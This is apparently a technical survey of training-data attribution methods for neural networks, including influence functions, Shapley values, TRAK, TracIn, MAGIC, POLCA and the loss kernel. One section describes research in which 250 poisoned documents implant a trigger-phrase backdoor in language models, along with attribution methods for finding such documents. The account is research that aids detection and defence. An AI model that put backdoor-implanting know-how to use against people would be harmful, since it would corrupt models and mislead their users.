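An example's effect depends on which other examples are in the training data. *Data Shapley* (2019) handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. If we add the training examples one at a time and retrain the model after each addition, an example's value is the average change in performance from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

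The Shapley value is the only way to assign values to training examples that meets a certain set of fairness conditions. Two of them are that an example that never changes performance gets zero and that interchangeable examples get the same value. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) points out that computing it often takes exponential time. A set of 100 examples has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so in practice researchers approximate the value. Fairness is also a different aim from choosing good training data, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) questions how well Shapley values help with that choice.

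In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as one of prediction. They train many networks on random subsets and record each network's output on one test image. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this output from which training images were present:

predicted output = b + Σ w_i (added over the images in the subset)

Here b is a constant and w_i is the weight of training image i. For CIFAR10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each network trained in 17 seconds, so training them all took about a week on a machine with eight processors. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the average outputs of newly trained networks was above 0.99. The researchers also used the formulas to find that, for about half the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images selected for that test image (0.4% of the total)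 could make networks misclassify it.

These methods can give different scores to the same example, even with perfect measurements. Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly if and only if its training data includes at least one of three identical pictures. The table shows how much credit each copy would get.

| Method | Training needed | Score for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One network per example, times repeats | 0 |
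| Feldman and Zhang, 70% subsets | 2,000 to 4,000 networks | 0.09 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 50% subsets | 300,000 networks for CIFAR10 | 0.25 |
| *Data Shapley* | Every possible subset, if exact | 0.33 |

If the training data contains three copies of an example, removing one changes nothing because two remain. In a random 70% subset, a copy matters only if both of the others are missing, which has a probability of 0.3² = 0.09. In a half-size subset, the probability is 0.25. A score of zero from leave-one-out retraining therefore doesn't show that the network learned nothing from the example. Similarly, removing one layer can understate its importance when other layers do the same work.

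### TRAK and a common test

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) try to match datamodels with only a handful of trained networks. They approximate each network by the linear formula that describes lazy training, using the slopes of the network's output as features. They shorten each list of slopes by random projection, replacing it with far fewer random combinations of the slopes. They then apply a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression and combine the results across networks. The formula divides by 1 minus the example's share of the curvature, the same correction that changed the estimate of 2.5 to the correct 2.

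Park and colleagues also introduced a common test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They train networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's output on a test example. For each subset, they add up a method's scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual outputs. TRAK could match datamodels on this test while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. It also predicted outputs much better than equally fast gradient-based methods such as TracIn.

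*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analysed the approximations mathematically. The leave-one-out formula added almost no error. Treating the network as linear added a lot of error, though highly influential examples still stood out. Random projection could hide even those examples if it kept too few numbers. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks.

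The LDS tests how well a method predicts the effect of removing many examples at once. Adding up the scores assumes that examples contribute independently, which is false for the three identical pictures. Testing single removals is harder because the effects are small. *LoRIF* (2026) tested them for 50 training examples with GPT2-small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order, and averaging over seeds reduced the remaining noise.

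### Poor agreement in deep networks

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 did not carry over to larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared estimated and actual influence for several image networks. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence.

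| Network | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Agreement was generally worse in deeper networks, and usually weaker still for a more typical test image. Penalizing large weights often helped. In a tiny network that classified flowers, it raised the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.97. In the small digit network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low estimated influence than for those with the highest.

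On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million could easily change the loss by less than that. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate these estimates.

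Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions disagree with leave-one-out retraining mostly because the two measure different things. A network retrained from scratch can reach a different solution, whereas the influence function covers only small movements from the current one. Researchers also usually add a damping term to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this further discourages large movements. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining can include the effect of longer training as well as that of removing an example. These differences accounted for most of the disagreement, and errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the Hessian were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

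They identify a question that influence functions do answer fairly well. Suppose someone takes the finished network and increases its loss on one training example, while keeping its predictions on the training data and its parameters as close as possible to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It minimises

(1/n) Σ D(new prediction on z_i, old prediction on z_i) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

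Here D measures how much a prediction has changed, θ_s denotes the finished network's parameters, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from them. The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of result on MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
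| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 training examples per network, so the individual correlations are imprecise. They also chose the examples at random, and most examples have little effect, which helps explain why agreement with retraining was worse than in Basu and colleagues' test. But the PBRF column is higher in every row. The PBRF is useful for finding examples that are mislabelled or that the current network depends on. It does not show what would have happened if an example had never been in the training data.

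### Calculating influence through the whole of training

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) return to the effect of the data on training itself. They fix the network's starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the finished network depends only on the weight given to each training example. Training is then one long calculation, so they can find the slope of a test loss with respect to each example's weight, which they call a metagradient.

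One algorithm estimates a training example's effect on the finished model by working backwards through the training steps, much as backpropagation works backwards through layers. At each step, it calculates how changing the example's weight in the loss would have altered that update, and how the change would have carried through to the finished model. This requires the network's state at every step, but storing all the states would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves a few and recomputes the others. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the algorithm and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

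MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR10 without a random 1% of its images, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, whereas the researchers had to rescale the earlier methods' predictions before plotting them together.

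The metagradient is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example still requires linear extrapolation. In the example with the four numbers, it would also predict 2.5 if training had reached the minimum. This is why MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, for example when Ilyas and Engstrom drop 20% instead of 1%. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have regular effects, and many standard training set-ups are not smooth. Starting from a network that has already trained for a few hundred steps can help, but MAGIC then does not estimate the effect of the data used in those steps.

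For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as one training run. That was about 15 minutes for the CIFAR10 network, much faster than TRAK for a single test image. For thousands of test images, TRAK takes less compute because most of its work doesn't have to be repeated. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the metagradients for many test examples together. *STRIDE* (2026) reduces compute by measuring the effects of removing groups of training examples, then working out the individual scores, assuming that effects add up and that only a few examples have much influence.

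Because MAGIC fixes the random seed, it predicts what would have happened to one particular network, while datamodels predict the average result of training new networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) favour a distributional view, in which removing an example changes the whole range of networks that training might produce. *LoRIF* follows this view when it averages over 50 seeds. To predict an average with MAGIC, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for many seeds.

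### Attribution in large language models

Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. Because backpropagation computes a layer's gradient from activations and error signals, EK-FAC can approximate the layer's Hessian with two smaller tables, one for the activations and one for the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian would have a trillion entries, but the two tables have 2 million in total.

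Researchers usually can't retrain a large model to test such estimates, so they often check whether the highest-scoring documents seem relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that Grosse and colleagues' results pointed to surface features of the text more than its meaning. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. TrackStar, another recent method, was worse than BM25 at finding documents that state a fact. BM25 is a standard search method that compares words and does not use the model.

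The influence estimates may still be right despite these results, because a document that states a fact may have had little effect if the model had already learned the fact elsewhere. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that BM25 does better in the comparison on some benchmarks and worse on others. That paper varies one property of the training text at a time and finds that repeated information and distracting passages make attribution less accurate.

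Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to build a better test of three influence methods. They chose a property of the text, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another without the sentences that had it. They then looked for test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not, which suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model something. They checked whether the influence methods gave the removed sentences high scores. They trained the models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

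On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself. How many were relevant, and in what way, depended on the property, the model's size and the method. These results support using influence scores to find text worth reading, but they don't show that removing any one high-scoring sentence would change the model. The methods scaled all gradients to the same length, so the scores rank sentences but do not predict a change in loss.

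A model can also learn from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and models still learned the pattern from related phrases. A list of direct examples would not fully explain how a model learned such a pattern.

The loss on a whole passage depends on its topic and wording as well as on the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. *Concept Influence* (2026) estimates each training example's effect on a chosen concept inside the model rather than on the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues report that this finds examples of a specific trait more directly than using the ordinary loss, which tends to pick out examples of general concepts in the prompt.

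### A behaviour implanted by 250 documents

A small set of documents can change a large model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a few documents to the training data, meant to make the models write nonsense after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

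At every model size, 250 added documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model did not need more, although it trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments with a different behaviour, success again depended mainly on the number of added examples, not their share of the data.

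In the fine-tuning experiments, models trained on the added examples scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without them. In another experiment, further training on ordinary text gradually weakened an implanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours, and they did not test whether behaviours implanted in pre-training survive the safety training that companies normally add afterwards.

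Removing one of the 250 documents would probably make little difference, so leave-one-out retraining could give each a score near zero even though together they caused the behaviour. Scoring groups of examples may work better. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a group by how much information about a prediction is lost when the group is removed. In controlled tests, this method found the examples that had implanted a behaviour.

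The average training loss would hardly reveal the documents, because they contained only about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Even if the loss on each of those 420,000 tokens fell by 10, the average would fall by only about 0.000016.

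## Dividing the loss by example and by layer at the same time

Influence methods estimate how a training example affects the loss on a test example, but they usually don't show which layers contributed to the effect. Loss Change Allocation (LCA) divides the change in loss among layers, but not among training examples. For plain gradient descent, a single formula splits the change by both example and layer, which reveals effects that cancel out when it is split only one way.

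### Three ways to add up one step

A step of plain gradient descent on a mini-batch B changes the weights of layer l by

Δθ_l = −(η/|B|) Σ_j ∇_l ℓ_j

Here η is the learning rate, |B| is the number of examples in the batch, and ∇_l ℓ_j is the list of slopes of the loss on training example j with respect to that layer's weights. If the step is small, the loss on any example i changes by about slope times movement, added up over the layers:

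Δℓ_i ≈ −(η/|B|) Σ_j Σ_l ⟨∇_l ℓ_i, ∇_l ℓ_j⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. Each term measures how much training on example j affected the loss for example i through layer l. A positive dot product means this effect lowered the loss.

Summing the terms over j and averaging over i gives one number per layer, the first-order version of LCA. Summing them over the layers l gives one number for each pair of examples, the basis of a method called TracIn. Summing them over both j and l gives the change in a single example's loss curve.

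A single training step of Alasmary's digit network has about 23 million terms, one for each combination of 60,000 training images, 128 batch images and three layers. Researchers therefore nearly always sum some of the terms before storing the results. They also need to measure the effect on examples outside the batch because, as with LCA, slopes computed from the batch alone would make every layer seem to lower the loss.

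Each term is cheaper to compute than it looks. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, describe a known shortcut for layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix:

⟨∇_l ℓ_i, ∇_l ℓ_j⟩ = (δ_i · δ_j) × (a_i · a_j)

As before, δ denotes the layer's error signals and a denotes the activations that enter it. Two examples affect each other strongly through a layer if they produce similar activations at its input and need similar corrections to its output.

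### Two layers that cancel

Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden node with no activation function, and one output weight. The hidden weights are 1 and 0, the output weight is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Training example j has inputs (1, −2) and correct answer 2, and example i has inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 4. The network outputs 1 for both, which is too low by 1 for j and by 3 for i.

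| Layer | Slopes on i | Slopes on j | Dot product | Change in the loss on i when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | (−3, −3) | (−1, 2) | −3 | +0.03 |
| Output | −3 | −1 | +3 | −0.03 |

Training on j lowers the loss on i through the output layer and raises it by the same amount through the hidden layer, so the loss stays at 4.5, apart from an increase of 0.0003 due to curvature. Freezing the hidden layer for this step would lower the loss on i to 4.47.

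The shortcut formula shows that the disagreement comes from the layers' inputs. Both outputs need to rise, so the error signals have the same sign in both layers. But the hidden layer receives (1, 1) and (1, −2), whose dot product is −1, while the output layer receives an activation of 1 for both examples, which gives a product of 1.

Neither the loss curve for i nor a score for the pair would reveal these opposite effects. They cancel within one example, whereas in zero-sum learning, falls in the loss on some examples cancel rises on others.

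Like LCA, the terms also depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling the hidden weights and halving the output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, but the two dot products become −0.75 and +12, so training on j would now lower the loss on i. The terms correctly describe the effect of the next training step on each network, but not a fixed relationship between the two examples.

### TracIn adds up the layers

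Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised case in which each training step uses one example. Any change in a test example's loss during a step is then due to the training example used in that step. Over the whole run, these changes add up exactly to the fall in the test example's loss.

This version is impractical. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow. With a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the actual change in loss among its members, but the first-order formula divides it automatically because the update is a sum over examples. TracIn adds up the resulting dot products over every step that used the training example z:

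TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_t (η_t/|B|) ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩

A positive score means that training on z lowered the loss on the test example z′. Most training runs don't record every step, so the practical version uses the gradients at a few saved checkpoints, as if the network had trained on every example once between each checkpoint and the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this approximation can make the estimates less accurate.

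The choice of checkpoints matters because networks learn different things at different times. Garima and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR10 and used TracIn to find the mistakes. With the 30th checkpoint, TracIn highlighted more mislabelled deer and frogs, and with the 150th, more mislabelled trucks. Late checkpoints added little, since the gradients were tiny by then.

To find the mistakes, they ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. With influence functions and representer points, a method explained below, the first fifth contained less than half. But an example's influence on itself at a checkpoint is the squared length of its gradient, so this test shows that mislabelled images have large gradients, not that TracIn correctly measures one example's influence on another.

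Large gradients can also make outliers in the training data seem more influential than they are, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). When Garima and colleagues looked for training examples that explained a particular prediction, they filtered out the misclassified ones, which had high scores for many different test examples.

TracIn does not estimate the effect of removing a training example. It would credit each of the three identical pictures described earlier whenever the network trained on that picture, although removing any one of them would change nothing.

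### Large steps, momentum and Adam

The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step. But a correlation can be high even when every prediction is too large. Lan and colleagues found that first-order estimates of the total fall in loss could be more than ten times the actual fall.

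Large steps are the easiest problem to fix. LCA replaces the slope at the start of a step with the average slope along it. Averaging ∇_l ℓ_i in the same way makes the formula exact for plain gradient descent, because the weight update is still a sum over the examples in the batch.

With momentum, each update includes gradients from earlier batches. At the usual setting of 0.9, the current batch has a tenth of the total weight in an update, so crediting the whole update to that batch is wrong. The update is still a sum over examples, but the sum has to include examples from earlier batches, with their gradients as computed at the time.

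The formula fails more seriously with the optimiser Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Suppose a test example has slopes (1, 1) and a training example has slopes (10, −2). The dot product is 8, so training on the second example should lower the loss on the first. But if Adam divides the two steps by 20 and 1, the sum becomes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the loss rises. The divisors also depend on the gradients of all the examples in the batch, so the update is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each example.

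Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by holding Adam's running estimates fixed while they calculate each example's effect. Their scores correlated above 0.99 with the changes in loss from actual single steps of Adam. For scores that assumed plain gradient descent, they report correlations from 0.11 to 0.84 in different comparisons. The method slowed GPT-2 Small's training by only about 5%.

Scores that are accurate for single training steps may not predict the result of retraining, so Ding and colleagues tested retraining separately. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% of 5,000 training sentences from film reviews and retrained a small language model. It classified 88.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 87.0% after random removal. When they removed 30%, the advantage over random removal was 0.8 percentage points, or about seven of the 872 test sentences.

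*OptiSelect* (2026) argues that every optimiser creates its own pattern of influence between examples. It also describes LESS, a version of TracIn that accounts for Adam's divisors. When used to choose fine-tuning data for models trained with Adam, LESS consistently worked better than a version designed for plain gradient descent.

### A prediction as a sum over training examples

Researchers can also divide a finished network's prediction among its training examples without following the training steps. Yeh, Kim and colleagues do this for the output layer in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

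As before, let the output be W · h(x), where h(x) is the features that enter the output layer. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on large output weights, and continues until the slope with respect to W is zero:

(1/n) Σ δ_i h(x_i)ᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W and multiplying by the features of a new input x gives

W · h(x) = Σ α_i × (h(x_i) · h(x)), where α_i = −δ_i/(2λn)

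So the prediction is a sum with one term for each training example. A training example contributes a lot if its features resemble those of the new input and the network still has a large error on that example. Positive terms raise the score for a class and negative ones lower it.

In one case, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that most lowered the score for "antelope" showed antelopes alongside other animals and were labelled as the other animal. These images had apparently taught the network to ignore small antelopes near larger animals.

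The sum is exact, but the sizes of its terms depend on the penalty. Suppose two training examples each have a single feature equal to 1, and their correct answers are 2 and 0. With a squared-error loss and λ = 0.5, training gives W = 0.5, which is the sum of 0.75 from the first example and −0.25 from the second. With λ = 0.005, W is 0.99 and the contributions are about 50.5 and −49.5. The prediction has less than doubled, but the individual contributions are far larger and nearly cancel.

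Ordinary training rarely brings the slope of the loss to exactly zero, so Yeh and colleagues keep an existing network's hidden layers and fit a new output layer that meets the conditions and closely copies the old outputs. For an image network trained on CIFAR10, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the new and old outputs was almost 1.

The sum treats the features as given. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this as a drawback compared with influence functions, which can use the whole network. The drawback is serious for studying memorisation, which Feldman and Zhang found takes place mostly in the hidden layers. Training on an example could have produced the features that make a prediction possible, even if that example has a small term in the sum.

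### Which layer's gradients to use

Gradients for every layer of a large network take a lot of computation, so researchers often calculate a training example's influence from the output layer alone. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a bad choice because the effects of different examples on that layer tend to cancel out.

If one training example pushes a weight up and another pushes it down equally hard, the weight doesn't move, yet TracIn can give both examples large scores. This cancellation can be measured by adding up the lengths of all the examples' separate pushes on a layer's weights and dividing the total by how far the weights actually moved. The ratio has been calculated for a small network that sorts news articles by topic.

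They then removed the training examples that seemed most helpful for particular test articles, retrained the network and recorded the change in its prediction for the correct class. If the method is good, removing these examples should lower that prediction a lot, and removing the examples that seemed most harmful should raise it.

| Layer used for the scores | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing "helpful" examples | Change after removing "harmful" examples |
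|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

In language models, the first layer is the table of word embeddings. A training sentence changes only the embeddings of the words in it, so two sentences can influence each other through this layer only if they share a word or a special marker, such as the one for the start of a sentence. The method still does more than match words, because the gradient for an embedding passes back through all the later layers and so also depends on the word's meaning in context.

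For example, "not" in "I do not like him" had a score of 0.34 with "not" in "I do not like to read", but only −0.05 with "not" in a sentence beginning "She not only started playing the piano". On three classification tasks with BERT language models, removing examples chosen by their embedding gradients changed predictions 4 to 10 times as much as removing those chosen by earlier methods.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the explanation and the general recommendation. They added wrong labels to eight language datasets and fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence scores and trained again. The cancellation ratio had little or no correlation with the resulting accuracy.

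They also prove that a weight with extreme cancellation can be useful, for instance in finding wrong labels. Suppose a correctly labelled training example pushes a weight up and a mislabelled one pushes it down equally hard. The weight doesn't move, but the two training examples get opposite scores when they are scored against a test example that would benefit from a higher weight.

For the larger models, early and middle attention layers usually worked better than the embeddings. For Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10% to 15% higher accuracy than the worst. For the smaller RoBERTa-Large, TracIn worked best with the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. For Llama-3.2 1B, none of the methods beat removing examples at random.

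The output layer usually did badly in these tests too, partly because of how the scores were combined. Vitel and Chhabra normally averaged the scores over layers and test examples, which lets opposite scores cancel, as the +3 and −3 did above, and a few large scores dominate. They tried voting instead, in which the training examples that look most harmful receive votes for each layer and each correctly classified test example. Voting moved TracIn on Mistral's output layer from 12th place to a tie for first among the methods and layers they compared.

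The two papers also test different uses of influence. Yeh and colleagues look for examples that affect one particular prediction, where a shared word may be a strong clue, while Vitel and Chhabra look for examples that harm accuracy on a whole test set. The best layer may therefore depend on the purpose as well as the model. The results from one small news classifier are too narrow to show which layer is best for large language models.

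### POLCA uses directions instead of layers

A layer can contain millions of weights that serve many purposes, and one skill can depend on weights in several layers. POLCA, which Kangaslahti and colleagues developed from LCA, therefore divides the loss on each example among directions in parameter space. A direction is a fixed combination of weight changes, such as raising one weight by twice as much as another is lowered.

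The method first chooses a set of directions, each with length 1. At intervals during training, it calculates the Hessian of the average loss and adds the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Along some of these directions, the weights only swing back and forth across a valley in the loss, so the method discards any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.

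It then calculates how much movement along each direction b changed the loss on each example x between two checkpoints:

POLCA(x, b) ≈ g × m + ½ × c × m²

Here m is how far the parameters moved along b, and g and c are the slope and curvature of the example's loss in that direction. The first term is the LCA formula with a direction in place of a single weight. The second term corrects for how the slope changes during the movement. This change could be large because the method chooses directions in which the loss curves sharply. Calculating c exactly for every example would take too long, so the method estimates it from the curvature of the average loss and the change in the example's own slope.

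Adding up these values over time gives a loss curve for each example along each direction. For each direction, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. The same example can therefore belong to different groups along different directions, which makes sense if it requires more than one skill.

The calculation uses the actual movement of the parameters, so it works with any optimiser, including AdamW, which Kangaslahti and colleagues used. It shows which examples benefited from a movement, but not which training examples caused it. A direction can include weights from every layer, so it may not show where a skill is located.

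One test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 257 + 165, for example, the model has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds. Ordinary loss curves clearly separated the positions of the digits in the answer, but did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't.

The table shows the highest share of digits with a carry in any one group, and the share of groups with a "hidden breakthrough". A group has a hidden breakthrough if its typical curve began its sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

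| Curves used for grouping | Highest share with a carry | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 0.514 | 0% |
| LCA | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

With random digits, 45% to 50% of sums carry into the tens or hundreds place, so a group with 51.4% carries is hardly better than chance. Almost all the sums in the best POLCA group had carries, and the group contained about 74% of the carries that the algorithm had assigned to groups.

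The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. POLCA makes a separate set of groups for each of up to 50 directions, which gives it many chances to produce a group with a high share of carries, while the ordinary loss curves produce only one set. The LCA version used 50 of the 9 million parameters, chosen because they were largest at the end of training. Random directions also produced a group with 90% carries, so much of the improvement on this measure did not depend on the Hessian, but the Hessian directions were much better for finding late breakthroughs.

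Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell on phrases that rename a noun and rose on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Groups based on ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

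These descriptions are less certain than the results for the carries. An automatic label only had to fit about 70% of a group, and the researchers refined the labels by hand after reading ten typical examples. For each direction, they also excluded more than half of the tokens on average, because the loss on those tokens had risen along that direction.

Both models had only three layers. Larger models would make it harder to calculate the Hessian directions and save enough checkpoints. The addition experiment measured losses at least every 20 steps, and the Wikipedia experiment every 200. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question, because even a steep direction may combine several skills.

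### The layer where a prediction settles

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) examine how a trained image network processes each example layer by layer, without using the example's loss. After each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to the example's and take their most common class. The example's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this class matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer.

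For example, if the nearest neighbours after layers 0 to 4 give "cat", "dog", "cat", "dog" and "dog", and the network's output is "dog", the prediction depth is 3. The match after layer 1 doesn't count because the neighbours give "cat" again after layer 2.

Prediction depths tended to be low for clear images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones. The depths were similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across network designs. Images with low depths were also usually learned earlier in training.

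An experiment in which 40% of the labels were random showed the same pattern over training time and across layers. Early in training, the network tended to put mislabelled images in their correct class, and it learned the wrong labels later. In the trained network, the early layers grouped these images with their correct class, and the later layers grouped them with the wrong one.

An image's depth can depend on whether the network has trained on it. Baldock and colleagues use this to separate four kinds of example, which they illustrate with birds from CIFAR10.

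| Depth when not in the training data | Depth when in the training data | Kind of example | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class | Birds flying against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous without its label | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds |

An example of any of the last three kinds could have a high loss. Distinguishing these kinds also revealed images that the network classified correctly in its middle layers but got wrong at the output. On the 100 images that were most ambiguous without their labels, the full network was right only 25% of the time when it had not trained on them, whereas the nearest neighbours after layer 4 gave the right class 98% of the time.

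This is not yet a practical way to improve a classifier. Baldock and colleagues needed the correct labels to select these images, because they chose them partly by how quickly a network matched them to their correct class after training on them. Prediction depth also marks the layer at which a class becomes readable from the activations, but it does not identify which layer caused the final answer. They tested only image classifiers and do not claim that lower prediction depths would be enough to make a network accurate.

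### Losses that change together

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare examples by changing a finished network's weights slightly, many times over, and recording the loss on every example each time. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, the network probably processes them in similar ways. (The first author's surname has nothing to do with the optimiser.)

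Suppose four altered networks have losses of 1, 3, 1 and 3 on one example, 2, 4, 2 and 4 on a second, and 1, 1, 3 and 3 on a third. The first two examples respond identically to the changes, and their losses have a covariance of 1. The first and third have a covariance of 0. The loss kernel is the table of these covariances for all pairs of examples:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Here w is the altered weights. If the changes were small, independent and of the same typical size for every weight, K would be proportional to Σ_l ⟨∇_l ℓ(z), ∇_l ℓ(z′)⟩, the same sum over layers that TracIn uses at one checkpoint. Adam and colleagues instead choose changes that keep the average training loss low. This allows larger changes in directions that hardly affect the loss, much as the inverse Hessian gives such directions more weight in an influence function. To sample the altered weights, they use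 gradient descent with added noise and a pull towards the trained values.

They first tested the kernel on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Covariances were close to zero between addition and division problems and much larger within each task. A map based on the kernel showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for the trivial problems of dividing zero by a number. This is consistent with the network solving the two tasks separately, but the researchers could not confirm it because they had not worked out the network's internal calculations.

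The comparison for an Inception network trained on ImageNet used 10,000 images outside its training set. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, birds and insects each formed their own region. The kernel had no clear structure before training. During training, broad groups such as animals appeared before finer ones such as dogs.

The ImageNet calculation took three hours on four Nvidia A100 processors. Its results depend on how strongly the sampling pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The sampling also changes all the layers at once, so a high covariance in the kernel shows that two examples are sensitive to the same changes, but not which layer that shared sensitivity comes from.

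## Training objectives that give layers and neurons identifiable roles

The methods described so far examine networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers can instead change the training objective so that they know in advance what a layer, a neuron or a group of examples is supposed to contribute. This may make the network less accurate, and training can satisfy the new objective in an unintended way.

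### One layer at a time

In *Forward Thinking*, Hettinger, Christensen and colleagues (2017) train a network with one hidden layer, then freeze that layer and discard the output layer. They run the training data through the frozen layer and train another one-hidden-layer network on the resulting activations. They repeat this until extra layers stop helping.

Every hidden layer therefore has its own loss. If the successive small networks reach losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the second layer lowered the loss by 0.4 and the third by 0.1, given the layers below them.

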